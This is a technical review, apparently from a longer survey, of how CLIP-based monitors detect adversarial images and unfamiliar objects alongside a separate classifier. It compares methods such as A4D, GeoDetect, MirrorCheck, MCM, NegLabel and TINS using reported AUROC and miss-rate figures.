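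### Ten captions about damage

Krakover and colleagues call their detector A4D, short for "Attack- and Architecture-Agnostic Adversarial Detector". They found that even faint perturbations shift CLIP embeddings, that stronger ones shift them further, and that the direction of the shifts is not random. A4D uses text to describe where attacked images end up in the embedding space. Its ten captions include "An image with corrupted pixels", "An image with unnatural texture" and "An image that contains tampering".

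The set-up needs 200 clean images of the kind the primary system will receive:

1. CLIP computes the cosine similarity between each clean image and each caption, which gives a table of 200 rows and 10 columns.
2. A4D standardises each column by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation. A value of 1 then means one standard deviation above normal for that caption.
3. Principal component analysis finds the weighted combination of the ten columns that varies most across the clean images. The ten weights form a vector $v_1$ of length one.
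4. For a new image, A4D computes the ten similarities, standardises them with the stored means and deviations to get $\tilde u$, and outputs the score $s = \tilde u \cdot v_1$.

Suppose there were only three captions, with weights 0.60, 0.60 and 0.53, and a new image measured 1.5, 1.0 and 1.0 standard deviations above normal on them. Its score would be 0.90 + 0.60 + 0.53 = 2.03, while clean images average zero.

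The third step is a little odd because the weights come from clean images alone, and nothing guarantees that attacks shift images along the direction in which clean images differ most. Principal component analysis also does not fix the sign of $v_1$, so the builder has to decide which end of the scale counts as suspicious. The weighting seems to matter little, though. With DeiT-Small as the classifier under attack, the principal component gave an average AUROC of 0.925, and a simple mean over the captions gave 0.910.

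The main tests used Tiny-ImageNet, a set of small images in 200 classes. The attacks were designed against one of four classifiers, without taking CLIP into account. BIM, one of the attacks, repeats FGSM's step several times and is closely related to PGD.

| Classifier under attack | FGSM | PGD | AutoAttack | BIM | Carlini-Wagner | DeepFool | Square | Average AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
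| Wide-ResNet | 0.996 | 0.997 | 0.998 | 0.994 | 0.780 | 0.776 | 0.936 | 0.925 |
| ResNet34 | 0.947 | 0.980 | 0.968 | 0.963 | 0.863 | 0.856 | 0.956 | 0.933 |
| DeiT-Small | 0.992 | 0.982 | 0.984 | 0.978 | 0.773 | 0.786 | 0.978 | 0.925 |
| ConvNeXt-Tiny | 0.938 | 0.954 | 0.979 | 0.832 | 0.628 | 0.635 | 0.982 | 0.850 |

The averages depend heavily on which attacks are in the table. Four of the seven columns are FGSM or related attacks, counting AutoAttack, which includes two versions of PGD. An operator facing Carlini-Wagner or DeepFool can expect an AUROC between 0.63 and 0.86. A4D is classifier-agnostic in that it needs no access to the classifier, but its performance still varies with the classifier because the same attack produces different perturbations on different networks.

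Krakover and colleagues attribute the weak results in the Carlini-Wagner and DeepFool columns to the shape of the perturbations. CLIP reacts to noise, and most of the attacks add something that looks like noise, but these two change pixels mainly along the outlines of objects. To check this, the researchers extracted the edges of each image and of its perturbation, and measured how well the two matched in 200 images per attack. The match was closest for Carlini-Wagner and DeepFool.

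The size of a perturbation may matter as much as its shape. Carlini-Wagner and DeepFool both search for a very small change that fools the classifier, whereas the other attacks could make changes of up to 8/255 and probably used most of that range. Since CLIP's embedding moves less under weaker attacks, Carlini-Wagner and DeepFool would be hard to detect even if their perturbations looked like noise. A comparison of seven attacks on one classifier cannot separate the effect of size from that of shape.

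Krakover and colleagues used wavelets to estimate the noise in each image. This estimate matched or beat A4D at detecting FGSM attacks on three of the four classifiers, but it was no better than chance at detecting Carlini-Wagner or DeepFool attacks on any of them. So CLIP adds little where the noise is obvious, but it picks up something in the harder cases that a noise estimate misses. Text is not the whole reason, because a detector that uses CLIP's image embedding without captions also works, though less well.

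### How far "zero-shot" goes

Krakover and colleagues describe A4D as zero-shot because it needs no training on attacked images. The means, deviations and weights do all come from the 200 clean images. But the researchers chose the captions by hand based on their performance on a validation set, and used a validation set that contained attacked images to choose how to combine the similarities.

The choice of captions matters because a caption's meaning does not predict how well it works. "An image with noise" is on the list, but "A noisy image" barely separates clean images from attacked ones for any of the attacks. Someone who wrote ten sensible captions without attacked images to test them on could easily end up with a worse detector.

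The validation and test results also overlap. The scores for DeiT-Small are identical in the validation experiment and the main results for all seven attacks, so they are better read as performance on the data that shaped the design. The other three classifiers are a fairer test, and A4D did about as well on two of them, but they were tested on the same seven attacks. A harder test would use a type of attack that played no part in choosing the captions. Still, picking ten phrases and one way to combine them leaves much less room for overfitting than training a network on attacked images.

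The obvious alternative is to train the monitor on attacked images. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) did this in *Unleashing the Power of Pre-trained Encoders for Universal Adversarial Attack Detection*. They added a small trainable layer to CLIP's image encoder and learned the prompts as vectors instead of writing them in words. Trained on 1,999 clean and 8,000 attacked photographs of faces, the detector was at least 99.8% accurate on each of eight gradient-based attacks. This work came before A4D, which Krakover and colleagues presented in 2026 at ECCV, a computer vision conference, and believed was the first use of CLIP for detecting attacks.

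The monitor also detected unfamiliar attacks fairly well. When Zhang and colleagues trained it on one attack and tested it on the others, accuracy ranged from 94.5% to 99.9%. The lowest figure came from training on FGSM and testing on TIPIM, an attack designed to hide a person's identity from face recognition. The macro-F1 score, which gives the clean and attacked classes equal weight, was only 84.4% in that test, so an unbalanced test set had inflated the accuracy. The task may also be fairly easy, since an ordinary ResNet-18 trained as a detector, without any language, reached 97.9% against FGSM.

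### A profile of ordinary prompts

The prompts do not have to mention damage. Vashagh and Razavi-Far use 70 general prompts in seven groups: animals, vehicles, people, food, objects, scenes and plants. CLIP computes the image's similarity to each prompt. An attack that makes CLIP classify a ship as a truck should change many of these similarities together, perhaps in a combination that clean images rarely produce.

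The detector reduces the 70 similarities, plus those of three slightly altered copies of the image, to 43 features:

| Features | Number | What they measure |
|---|---|---|
| Group statistics | 28 | Total positive similarity, mean, spread and maximum for each of the seven groups |
| Concentration | 2 | Whether one group dominates or the similarity is spread over several |
| Prompt graph | 5 | Whether prompts with related meanings have similar values |
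| Smoothing | 3 | How much the values change when each one moves towards those of related prompts |
| Distance from clean images | 2 | How unusual the values are in the two strongest groups |
| Stability | 2 | How much the embedding and the similarities change after a small shift, slight blur or change of contrast |
| Embedding length | 1 | The length of the image embedding |

The graph features start by linking each prompt to the prompts whose text embeddings are closest to its own. With $s_i$ for the image's similarity to prompt $i$ and $A_{ij}$ for the strength of the link between prompts $i$ and $j$, the main one is

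$$E = \sum_{i<j} A_{ij}(s_i - s_j)^2 .$$

It is large when an image matches one prompt well and a closely related prompt badly. The last feature in the table looks like a mistake, because the paper defines the embedding as already scaled to length one, which would make this feature 1 for every image.

A small neural network with three hidden layers turns the features into a score. It learns from clean and attacked images, while CLIP stays fixed. Vashagh and Razavi-Far tested the detector on three datasets with three versions of CLIP and five attacks: PGD, Carlini-Wagner, AutoAttack, MI-FGSM (which adds momentum to repeated FGSM steps) and Flow (which warps the image slightly instead of changing its colours). In the standard test, they trained a separate detector for each attack. In the cross-attack test, they trained on PGD alone and tested on the other four.

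They also tried a much simpler detector, which uses only CLIP's highest class probability, its confidence. These are the AUROCs, averaged over attacks and versions of CLIP:

| Dataset | Profile, trained on the same attack | Profile, trained on PGD and tested on the other four | Confidence, all five attacks | Confidence, the same four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.989 | 0.948 | 0.888 | 0.880 |
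| STL-10 | 0.984 | 0.940 | 0.749 | 0.757 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 0.977 | 0.956 | 0.944 | 0.947 |

The profile detector performed consistently, with a lowest score in any single test of 0.910 when it had trained on the same attack and 0.901 when it had not. The results on attacks it had not trained on are more relevant because an operator rarely knows which attack is coming.

On Tiny-ImageNet, however, the profile detector improves very little on the confidence score alone. Confidence alone beat it in 6 of the 15 standard tests and in 8 of the 12 cross-attack tests, without training on any attacked images. But the confidence score sometimes fails badly. It fell to 0.68 against Flow on one version of CLIP with Tiny-ImageNet, and to 0.58 against Carlini-Wagner on another with STL-10. The main reason to use the profile detector is therefore that it avoids these failures, though the confidence score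 is still worth running as a comparison.

The profile is also slower, because the altered copies require CLIP's image encoder to run four times per image. On an A100, a data-centre graphics card, the full detector took 29.3 milliseconds per CIFAR-10 image, compared with 5.9 for confidence. Using only the original image cut this to 12.8 milliseconds but lost the stability features, which were the most useful addition to the group statistics. In one test against PGD on CIFAR-10, removing them lowered the AUROC only from 0.987 to 0.972. At a false-alarm rate of 5%, though, the share of attacks caught fell from 93% to 87%, so almost twice as many were missed.

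### The missing separate classifier

In the profile detector's tests, every attack targeted the same CLIP model that supplied the detector's features, so there was no separate primary system. Anyone using the detector beside a traffic-sign classifier has to assume that an image made to fool the classifier also disturbs CLIP's profile. A4D makes this plausible for noise-like attacks, because its test images targeted other classifiers.

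The scores would probably be lower, however, if the attack targeted a classifier other than CLIP. An attack on CLIP succeeds only if it changes how CLIP encodes the image, so it is likely to change the image's similarities to animals, vehicles and so on, but an attack on another classifier can succeed while barely changing those similarities.

The stability features are the most useful addition, but they could be the first to stop working when an attack targets a network other than CLIP. Xing, Zhao and Sebe (2025), in *CLIP is Strong Enough to Fight Back*, added random noise to images and measured how far the CLIP embedding moved relative to its length. The embeddings of images attacked with PGD moved unusually little under weak noise, and began to move disproportionately only when the noise got stronger. They call this "false stability", meaning that the attack has pushed the image to a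 place in CLIP's embedding space where small changes have little effect. This may be part of why the stability features help so much, although Vashagh and Razavi-Far use shifts, blur and contrast instead of random noise. An attack on a different network is not designed to push the image to such a place in CLIP's space.

Some detectors rely even more directly on the attack being aimed at CLIP. *Backdoor as Probe* (2026) describes changing CLIP's weights so that one direction in a layer's output responds to attacks. On 1,000 clean and 1,000 attacked STL-10 images, the responses to the two groups overlapped substantially before the change. Afterwards, the responses to clean images stayed near zero, and those to attacked images rose well above them. This is useful for protecting CLIP, but it doesn't show how the altered layer responds to an image made to fool another model.

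### Measuring distance instead

A detector can skip the prompts and measure where an image's embedding lies relative to those of clean images. This is the natural comparison for prompt-based detectors, because it starts from the same embedding. Hasanebrahimi, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *GeoDetect*, tested four such measures. The simplest is the average distance to the nearest clean embeddings,

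$$\text{score}(z) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k} r_j(z),$$

where $r_j(z)$ is the distance from the new embedding $z$ to its $j$-th nearest neighbour in a random batch of clean ones. For CLIP the batch held 128 images and $k$ was 10.

The reasoning is that clean embeddings occupy only a small part of the available space. They vary a lot in a few directions and very little in the rest, and Hasanebrahimi and colleagues found this unevenness stronger in vision-language models than in an ordinary ImageNet classifier. An attack that ignores this structure tends to push the embedding in directions where clean embeddings vary little. The paper also proves that attacked embeddings are farther from random clean ones on average, but the proof assumes that attacked embeddings lie more than three times as far from the clean region as any clean embedding does. The argument therefore depends mostly on the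 measurements.

Those measurements are excellent for CLIP and much less so for one attack on ALBEF, a model that combines its image and text embeddings in a further encoder. The table gives AUROCs on ImageNet:

| Measure | What it computes | CLIP, attack on the image embedding | ALBEF, attack on the image embedding | ALBEF, attack on the combined embedding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbours | Average distance to the closest clean embeddings | 0.997 | 0.986 | 0.519 |
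| Mahalanobis distance | Distance from the clean average, scaled by how much clean embeddings vary in each direction | 0.966 | 0.999 | 0.814 |
| Kernel density | How densely clean embeddings surround the new one | 0.987 | 0.968 | 0.668 |
| Local intrinsic dimensionality | How quickly the number of neighbours grows with distance | 0.993 | 0.919 | 0.788 |

The nearest-neighbour measure caught 95% of the attacks on CLIP while wrongly flagging only 1.6% of clean images. At the same detection rate for the attack on ALBEF's combined embedding, it wrongly flagged 93.6% of clean images, which makes it useless against that attack. This is probably because the measure uses the image encoder's output, while the attack targets a later stage and can succeed without moving the image embedding very far.

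This matters when CLIP monitors a separate primary system, because an attacker targeting that system also has no need to move CLIP's image embedding. The near-perfect CLIP scores come from attacks on the embedding, which is what the detector measures. Although they are good evidence that distance works when CLIP is the target, they are weak evidence that it would work when CLIP monitors another classifier.

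It is also unclear whether prompts detect attacks better than distances do. Vashagh and Razavi-Far compared their profile with the same four kinds of measure on equal terms, and the profile did better, but only in tests where the attack also targeted the detector. For attacks that don't target the detector, the two papers used different attack settings and mostly different versions of CLIP, so their scores don't show which approach is better. Distances are faster to compute. In Vashagh and Razavi-Far's timings, the nearest-neighbour measure took 6.0 milliseconds per image, about a fifth of the time the full profile took.

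### Redrawing the picture from its caption

*MirrorCheck* (Fares, Ziu and colleagues, 2024) tests an image indirectly, using the caption that the generative vision-language model under attack gives for it. A text-to-image generator such as Stable Diffusion makes a new picture from that caption. If an attack makes the model describe a photograph of a dog as "a bowl of fruit", the generator draws fruit. An image encoder, usually from CLIP, embeds the original and the new picture, and the detector raises an alarm if the cosine similarity of the two embeddings is below a threshold.

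MirrorCheck uses the primary system's caption, or its class label if that system is an ordinary classifier, so it is not strictly an image-only detector. Like Multi-Shield, it checks for agreement, but it compares two images rather than two labels.

Generating a new picture seems to help. Fares and colleagues also tried using CLIP to compare the image directly with the model's answer, but this scored between 0.51 and 0.62 across their main tests, close to guessing. The main version of MirrorCheck scored between 0.67 and 0.99 on the same tests. It picks the generator and the encoders at random for each image and adds a little noise to the encoders' weights, which makes it harder for an attacker to prepare for them.

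Each test used 1,000 clean and 1,000 attacked images. Depending on the attack and the number of encoders, the detector's accuracy was:

- 62% to 99% for models that caption images or answer questions about them, with MiniGPT-4 at the bottom, between 62% and 67%;
- 72% to 86% for two ordinary classifiers, DenseNet and MobileNet.

On MiniGPT-4, several rival methods did much better, at about 85%. The classifier results are more relevant to the kind of monitor discussed so far, and they are unimpressive. A class label alone gives the generator little information. It can draw a dog, but probably in a different pose and place from the one in the photograph, so even clean images match their copies imperfectly.

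A detector with 87% accuracy can also raise many false alarms. In one test of a simpler version with fixed encoders, the detector caught 87% of attacks on a captioning model and flagged 13% of clean images. Fares and colleagues set the threshold where the gap between these two rates was largest. This method requires attacked images and treats a missed attack and a false alarm as equally bad. If attacks are rare, an operator would need a far stricter threshold, which would catch fewer attacks.

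The method is too slow for many uses. It took about 15 seconds per image, with 0.2 seconds to produce the caption, 5 to draw the new picture and 10 to compare the two images. Fares and colleagues report that cutting the drawing from 50 steps to 10 reduces the total to 1.2 seconds, though the comparison must also have become faster to reach that figure. Even 1.2 seconds is a long time in a moving car, but it could be acceptable for checking uploaded photographs.

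### Resisting an attack and reacting to it

MirrorCheck was only 37% accurate against an attack on the captioning model UniDiffuser when it used the CLIP encoder ViT-B/32. Attacked images matched their redrawn copies more closely than clean images matched theirs, with average similarities of 0.81 and 0.75. This was probably because the attacker had used the same encoder to build the attack. The encoder would then have matched the attacked photograph to the false caption, and the generator had drawn the copy from that caption. Fares and colleagues warn of this risk and recommend using several encoders.

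MirrorCheck therefore needs an encoder that resists the attack, just as Multi-Shield and VLAD need CLIP to resist it. *Foundation Model-oriented Robustness* (2023) gives this premise some support, reporting that CLIP holds up well against adversarial images made for other models, but the evidence is indirect and comes from FGSM.

By contrast, A4D, the response profiles and GeoDetect can raise an alarm only if the perturbation changes CLIP's embedding in a way that clean images rarely show. Despite these opposite requirements, A4D and Multi-Shield can both use CLIP to detect attacks on other classifiers, because an embedding can shift without changing which class fits best.

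A photograph of a stop sign might have a CLIP similarity of 0.30 to "a photo of a stop sign", 0.22 to "a photo of a speed limit sign" and 0.18 to "An image with corrupted pixels". If an attack on the classifier changes these values to 0.28, 0.21 and 0.21, CLIP still ranks "stop sign" first by a wide margin, so an agreement check would catch the classifier's wrong answer. If the standard deviation for the third caption is 0.01 across clean images, the rise of 0.03 is three standard deviations, and A4D would probably detect it too. Both monitors work because the attack moved the embedding far enough to be unusual but not far enough to change CLIP's label.

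Outside that range, the two kinds of monitor fail on different attacks. When a perturbation barely affects CLIP, the agreement check works best and a reactive detector has little change to measure. Carlini-Wagner and DeepFool attacks on ConvNeXt-Tiny, where A4D scored about 0.63, may be examples. When the perturbation transfers so well that CLIP gives the same wrong label as the classifier, the agreement check raises no alarm, but the embedding has probably moved far enough to give a reactive detector its best chance of catching the attack. Using both therefore makes sense against an attacker who ignores the monitor. For the same reason, replacing CLIP with a version that is less sensitive to perturbations should help the agreement check but could weaken the reactive detector.

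Stickers on a real sign are a less certain case, because captions about noise and corrupted pixels may not describe them. None of the seven attacks in the A4D tests was a patch or sticker. Square was the closest, but it was limited to the same faint budget of 8/255. Agreement checks have at least been tested against digital patches, in ViLAS.

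## Can it flag objects the primary system was never trained to recognise?

A traffic-sign classifier must label even a billboard as some sign, because its probabilities sum to one over the signs on its list and the list has no "none of these" option. The highest probability may happen to be low for a billboard, but the classifier was not trained to make it low, because every training image belonged to a listed class.

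CLIP has the same limitation if it only picks the best-fitting name from the same list. But a monitor using CLIP can also check whether that name fits much better than the others, and it can add names of objects missing from the list. Neither step requires images of the unfamiliar objects.

### Maximum concept matching

The standard method is maximum concept matching (MCM), which Ming, Cai and colleagues (2022), in *Delving into Out-of-Distribution Detection with Vision-Language Representations*, introduced. It needs only the class names and starts in the same way as zero-shot classification. With $s_i$ for the image's similarity to the prompt for class $i$, and $K$ classes in all, the score is the highest softmax probability:

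$$S_{\text{MCM}} = \max_i \frac{e^{s_i/\tau}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{s_j/\tau}}.$$

A low score means the image is probably unfamiliar. As with VLAD, the operator sets the threshold so that, for example, 95% of familiar images pass.

The temperature $\tau$ is the inverse of the logit scale. Ming and colleagues set it to 1, whereas CLIP's usual logit scale of 100 corresponds to 0.01. This makes the probabilities almost flat, but that does no harm here because the threshold is set on the same scale. The example below has four classes and invented similarities:

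| Image | Stop | Speed limit | Yield | No entry | MCM score, τ = 1 | Score at τ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear stop sign | 0.27 | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.271 | 0.9999 |
| Worn stop sign | 0.30 | 0.29 | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.267 | 0.73 |
| Billboard | 0.27 | 0.25 | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.255 | 0.81 |

The highest similarity alone cannot separate the clear stop sign from the billboard, since both reach 0.27. MCM can, because the billboard fits all four names about equally well. At a temperature of 0.01, the worn sign would look more suspicious than the billboard, because the score then depends mostly on the gap between the two best names. At a temperature of 1, the score is approximately

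$$S_{\text{MCM}} \approx \frac{1}{K}\left(1 + s_{\max} - \bar{s}\right),$$

where $\bar{s}$ is the average similarity over all the names. So MCM mostly measures how far the best name stands above the average, and a close runner-up does little damage.

Ming and colleagues' argument for the softmax relies on the same pattern. They observed that unfamiliar images tend to be about equally similar to all the class names, while familiar images are distinctly more similar to one or a few. They then proved that if unfamiliar images always behave this way, a softmax with a high enough temperature lets through no more of them than the highest similarity alone would. For one experiment with 100 classes, they estimated that any temperature above 0.65 was high enough. That estimate is sensitive to a threshold of about 0.011 that they read off a graph. If the true value were 0.0105, the minimum temperature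 would be about 1.25, and the proof would no longer cover their setting of 1.

The measurements are better evidence than the proof. Papers on this problem usually report FPR95, the share of unfamiliar images that the detector accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95% of familiar ones. For a monitor, this is the miss rate at a false-alarm rate of 5%. Ming and colleagues treated the 1,000 ImageNet classes as familiar and four other collections as unfamiliar: iNaturalist (plants and animals), SUN and Places (scenes), and Textures. The softmax lowered the average miss rate from 69.1% to 42.7%.

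Shorter lists made the task much easier. MCM missed 0.3% of the unfamiliar images with ten ImageNet classes and 32.6% with 100. With a list of car models, it missed less than 0.1%. A traffic-sign list is also short and narrow, so MCM should easily reject a landscape. These tests do not show whether it would reject a sign missing from the list.

### Several objects in one picture

CLIP summarises the whole image in one embedding, so a small familiar object can get lost among unfamiliar ones. Miyai, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *GL-MCM*, added a local score to deal with this. Their method also takes CLIP's embeddings of the separate regions of the image, a grid of 14 by 14, and applies the MCM formula to each region. The highest result over all regions and classes is the local score, and the final score is

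$$S_{\text{GL-MCM}} = S_{\text{MCM}} + \lambda\, S_{\text{local}}.$$

With a weight $\lambda$ of 0.5, the average miss rate on the ImageNet benchmark fell from 42.7% to 35.3%. The local score alone had a miss rate of 73.6%, probably because a single region often shows too little of a large object. On COCO pictures that each contained a familiar object and at least one unfamiliar one, GL-MCM with a weight of 1 lowered the miss rate from 74.0% to 62.2%.

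The test counts those COCO pictures as familiar, which may be the wrong choice for a monitor. If a photograph shows a stop sign and a mattress on the road, a high local score for the sign makes the whole picture look familiar. That is fine for a traffic-sign classifier, which only has to read the sign, but an object detector has to find everything on the road, so its monitor should flag the mattress. A lower $\lambda$ gives less weight to the sign but does not make the monitor check for the mattress.

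### Naming what else it might be

MCM can only compare how well the class names fit an image, so it doesn't flag a billboard that fits "speed limit sign" much better than the other names. Several later methods therefore add text describing other things the image might show.

NegLabel, which Jiang and colleagues introduced in 2024, takes these extra names from WordNet, a large database of English words. It keeps the words that are least similar to the class names and calls them negative labels. The score is the share of the image's total similarity that falls on the class names:

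$$S = \frac{\sum_{c} e^{s_c/\tau}}{\sum_{c} e^{s_c/\tau} + \sum_{m} e^{\hat{s}_m/\tau}},$$

where $\hat{s}_m$ is the similarity to negative label $m$. The temperature is usually 0.01, so the best-fitting texts dominate both sums. Suppose a billboard has a similarity of 0.25 to "stop sign", 0.24 to "speed limit sign" and 0.29 to the negative label "billboard". Its score is about 0.02, and the monitor raises an alarm. If the closest negative label were "garden", with a similarity of 0.15, the score would be almost 1 and the billboard would pass. The method depends on having a word that fits.

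Other methods choose the extra texts differently. EOE has a language model suggest objects that users might confuse with the known classes, and CSP refines NegLabel's vocabulary. *Concept Matching with Agent for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Lee, Cao and colleagues, 2024) uses neutral phrases that name no particular object. It adds as many of these phrases as there are classes, includes them in the denominator of the MCM formula, and leaves them out when choosing the best match. A familiar image should still fit its class name much better than any neutral phrase, while an unfamiliar image loses some of its probability to the neutral phrases.

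The average miss rate differed by almost 20 points between the best and worst neutral phrases. "A large photo of the scene we live in" did poorly on average but gave its best results on the SUN scenes. An operator can tailor the phrases this way only after finding out what kind of unfamiliar image to expect. *An Empirical Analysis of VLM-based OOD Detection* (Lee, Cao and colleagues, 2025) found that detectors of this kind tolerated ordinary image noise well but were very sensitive to the wording of their prompts.

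The extra text can also describe the absence of a class, as in "a photo with no stop sign". CLIPN, a 2023 method, uses such prompts, but it needs additional training because CLIP handles negation badly. This makes it less convenient than MCM, which works with any CLIP model as it is.

### The best results so far

The strongest recent methods add negative labels while they run. *TINS* (Yang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) starts with 2,000 negative labels and learns more from incoming images. When an image scores below 0.3, TINS treats it as probably unfamiliar and runs a 30-step search for a matching text embedding, which doesn't have to correspond to a real word. A penalty keeps the new embedding away from the average image embedding of each known class. TINS stores up to 2,000 of these learned negatives and uses them on later images.

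The table shows how results have improved since 2022. All the methods use the same CLIP model (ViT-B/16) and ImageNet benchmark. InterNeg (2026) also adapts as images arrive, and was the best of the methods that Yang and colleagues compared with TINS.

| Method | Extra information | Unfamiliar images missed | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest similarity only | None | 69.1% | 0.84 |
| MCM | None | 42.7% | 0.91 |
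| GL-MCM | Regions of the image | 35.3% | 0.92 |
| Concept Matching with Agent | Neutral phrases | 32.8% | 0.93 |
| EOE | Suggestions from a language model | 30.1% | 0.93 |
| NegLabel | Words from WordNet | 25.4% | 0.94 |
| CSP | Refined negative labels | 17.5% | 0.96 |
| InterNeg | Known-class images and arriving images | 14.0% | 0.97 |
| TINS | Known-class images and arriving images | 6.7% | 0.99 |

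A larger CLIP model seems to help less than a better set of texts. *Debiased Negative Mining Improves Out-of-distribution Detection with Pre-trained Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that NegLabel still misses 23.8% with the much larger ViT-L/14. Generative models have not made much difference at this scale either. *Vision Also You Need* (2026) describes a detector that uses one, and its miss rate was 0.58 points lower than EOE's in one ImageNet setting.

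TINS is no longer zero-shot, since it uses 16 photographs of each known class, or 16,000 for ImageNet. It also depends on correctly identifying the unfamiliar images it learns from. If it mistakes low-scoring familiar images for unfamiliar ones, it can learn to reject more familiar images. When Yang and colleagues removed its safeguards, the miss rate rose to 44.3%, worse than with NegLabel's fixed word list. They also chose the main settings on the same four collections that the table uses, so 6.7% is probably a little optimistic. But TINS beat InterNeg on other benchmarks too, so tuning is unlikely to explain the whole gain.

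### Where performance drops

Most of the images in these four collections, such as church interiors, are easy to tell from ImageNet objects like dog breeds and kitchen appliances. The cases that matter most for a traffic-sign classifier, such as foreign or new signs, are much closer to the signs it was trained on.

OpenOOD, a standard benchmark, reports these near cases separately from far ones. The next table gives the results with ImageNet as the familiar set. For comparison, it includes an image-only method that combines AugMix, which varies the training pictures, with ASH, which adjusts a trained classifier's internal activations before scoring them.

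| Method | Near images missed | Far images missed | Near AUROC | Far AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCM | 79.0% | 68.5% | 0.60 | 0.85 |
| NegLabel | 69.5% | 23.7% | 0.75 | 0.95 |
| InterNeg | 65.4% | 17.0% | 0.82 | 0.97 |
| TINS | 57.9% | 13.0% | 0.83 | 0.97 |
| AugMix with ASH (image-only) | not reported | not reported | 0.82 | 0.96 |

Even TINS misses more than half of the near cases. The image-only method has a similar AUROC, but it was trained on labelled ImageNet images.

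Objects that resemble the known classes are hard for NegLabel to flag, partly because it chooses negative labels that are far from the class names so that familiar images don't match them by accident. An unlisted traffic sign then has no suitable negative label, and nearly all of its similarity falls on the listed signs. Adding closer words would help with that sign but would also cause more false alarms on the listed ones.

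*Fi-ImageNet-1k* (Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues, 2026) provides an even harder test, drawn from ImageNet's own labelling errors. It collects 655 pictures from the validation set that belong to none of the 1,000 classes. One shows a Denison barb, a small fish, which ImageNet labelled as an electric ray. With image-only classifiers, the best of 21 detectors missed 64.4% of these pictures. CLIP-style models that used only the class names did worse, and for one of them the best detector missed 87.0%.

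Every combination that Rozumnyi and colleagues tested missed at least 51% of the unfamiliar objects. Since every image-only combination missed at least 64.4%, the lowest figures presumably came from image-text models with negative labels. Negative labels may therefore help even on this test, but a monitor that misses half the unfamiliar objects is a weak safeguard. The test is close to a worst case, however, because human labellers had already confused these pictures with a known class.

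CLIP-style models also cannot match some things to their names at all. In *What Remains OOD?*, Luo, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested 37 models on 560 unusual concepts, including recent, fictional and culturally specific ones. They counted an image as recognised if its similarity to the concept's name exceeded a level that only about 5% of ordinary reference images reached for any name on the list. Every model recognised fewer than 80% of the images in the full set and fewer than 60% in a harder subset. Newer models were not reliably better. The average on the harder subset was 51.4% for models from 2024 and 52.4% for those from 2025.

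This limits how much negative labels can help, because adding the right word is useless if the model doesn't connect it with the picture. The true figures may be somewhat better, however, because Luo and colleagues did not remove every irrelevant picture from their web searches. They also built the harder subset from images that matched their assigned names poorly, which would tend to keep wrongly labelled pictures along with difficult ones.

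These methods are also supposed to accept familiar objects in a different style, such as a sketch of a dog when dogs are on the list. Yang and colleagues tested this by using sketches of ImageNet objects as the familiar images. NegLabel missed 27.4% of the unfamiliar pictures, only slightly more than with photographs. But for FPR95, the threshold is set on the familiar images in each test, which here were the sketches. The result therefore doesn't show how many false alarms a monitor would raise on sketches if its threshold had been set on photographs.

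### The same encoder without text

MCM's good results do not by themselves show that text is responsible, because CLIP's image encoder may be good enough on its own. A fair comparison keeps the encoder and removes the text. Ming and colleagues did this in several ways with CLIP-B/16:

| Detector | Trained on labelled ImageNet pictures | Unfamiliar images missed | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance to the average image of each class | Yes | not reported | 0.73 |
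| Highest probability of a trained classifier | Yes | 59.9% | 0.82 |
| MCM | No | 42.7% | 0.91 |
| Energy score of a trained classifier | Yes | 35.9% | 0.92 |

The trained classifiers add one layer to CLIP's frozen image encoder. The energy score, $\log\sum_k e^{z_k}$, keeps the overall level of the class scores $z_k$, which a softmax discards. With this score, the image-only classifier did slightly better than MCM. With a larger CLIP model, its miss rate was almost nine points lower than MCM's.

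Ming and colleagues cite the distance result to argue that text is better than images alone, but the energy result is at least as relevant. It suggests that text mainly replaces the labelled pictures. That is a large advantage for someone who has a list of classes and no training data, but a smaller one for the operator of a traffic-sign classifier, who presumably has the pictures used to train it.

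The result also depends on the type of unfamiliar image. In a test with ten familiar ImageNet classes and 20 similar but unfamiliar ones, MCM missed 5.0% of the unfamiliar images and the Mahalanobis distance missed 78.3%. In another test, the familiar images showed birds and the unfamiliar ones showed other objects against the same backgrounds. The Mahalanobis distance did better in that test, missing 2.2% while MCM missed 5.9%.

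Comparisons between different encoders are harder to interpret. Lee and colleagues' 2025 analysis found an average miss rate of 32.9% for a CLIP detector and 52.6% for the best image-only one, but the image-only models were trained on ImageNet alone. Text cannot explain the whole gap, because *Adapting Contrastive Language-Image Pretrained (CLIP) Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2023) had already found that the image features of a large CLIP model worked better for this task than features from ordinary ImageNet training. An image-only model that was also trained on a very large collection can outperform CLIP. In *Equipping Vision Foundation Model with Mixture of Experts for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025), DINOv2 had a miss rate of 17.2% in one test with closely related classes, compared with 29.9% for CLIP.

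All these results assume that nobody has altered the unfamiliar image to make it look familiar. Fort (2022), in *Adversarial vulnerability of powerful near out-of-distribution detection*, attacked the detectors on 128 test images, changing each pixel by at most 1/255. The AUROC of a CLIP detector fell from 0.95 to below 0.10, meaning it nearly always rated the altered unfamiliar images as more familiar than real familiar ones. The AUROC of three image-only detectors fell less, to between 0.27 and 0.72.

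### Guarding a separate classifier

Nearly all of these experiments guard CLIP's own classification: CLIP names the familiar images and rejects the rest. There is no separate primary system.

For unfamiliar objects, this gap is less serious than it was for attacks. MCM and NegLabel don't use a classifier's answer, so an image gets the same score whichever classifier runs beside them. A closed-set classifier is also wrong about every unfamiliar object, since the right answer isn't on its list. Every unfamiliar object the monitor catches is therefore a classifier mistake, and the miss rates should apply to any classifier with the same list of classes.

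The false alarms carry over too, and a separate classifier makes them harder to justify. They occur on familiar images that CLIP matches poorly but a specialist classifier may recognise easily. This is a particular risk with German traffic signs, which CLIP recognises badly. A change of style can cause the opposite problem. CLIP may match a faded or cartoon stop sign to the right name with a high score, while the classifier, trained only on ordinary signs, misclassifies it. The monitor then raises no alarm because the object is on the list.

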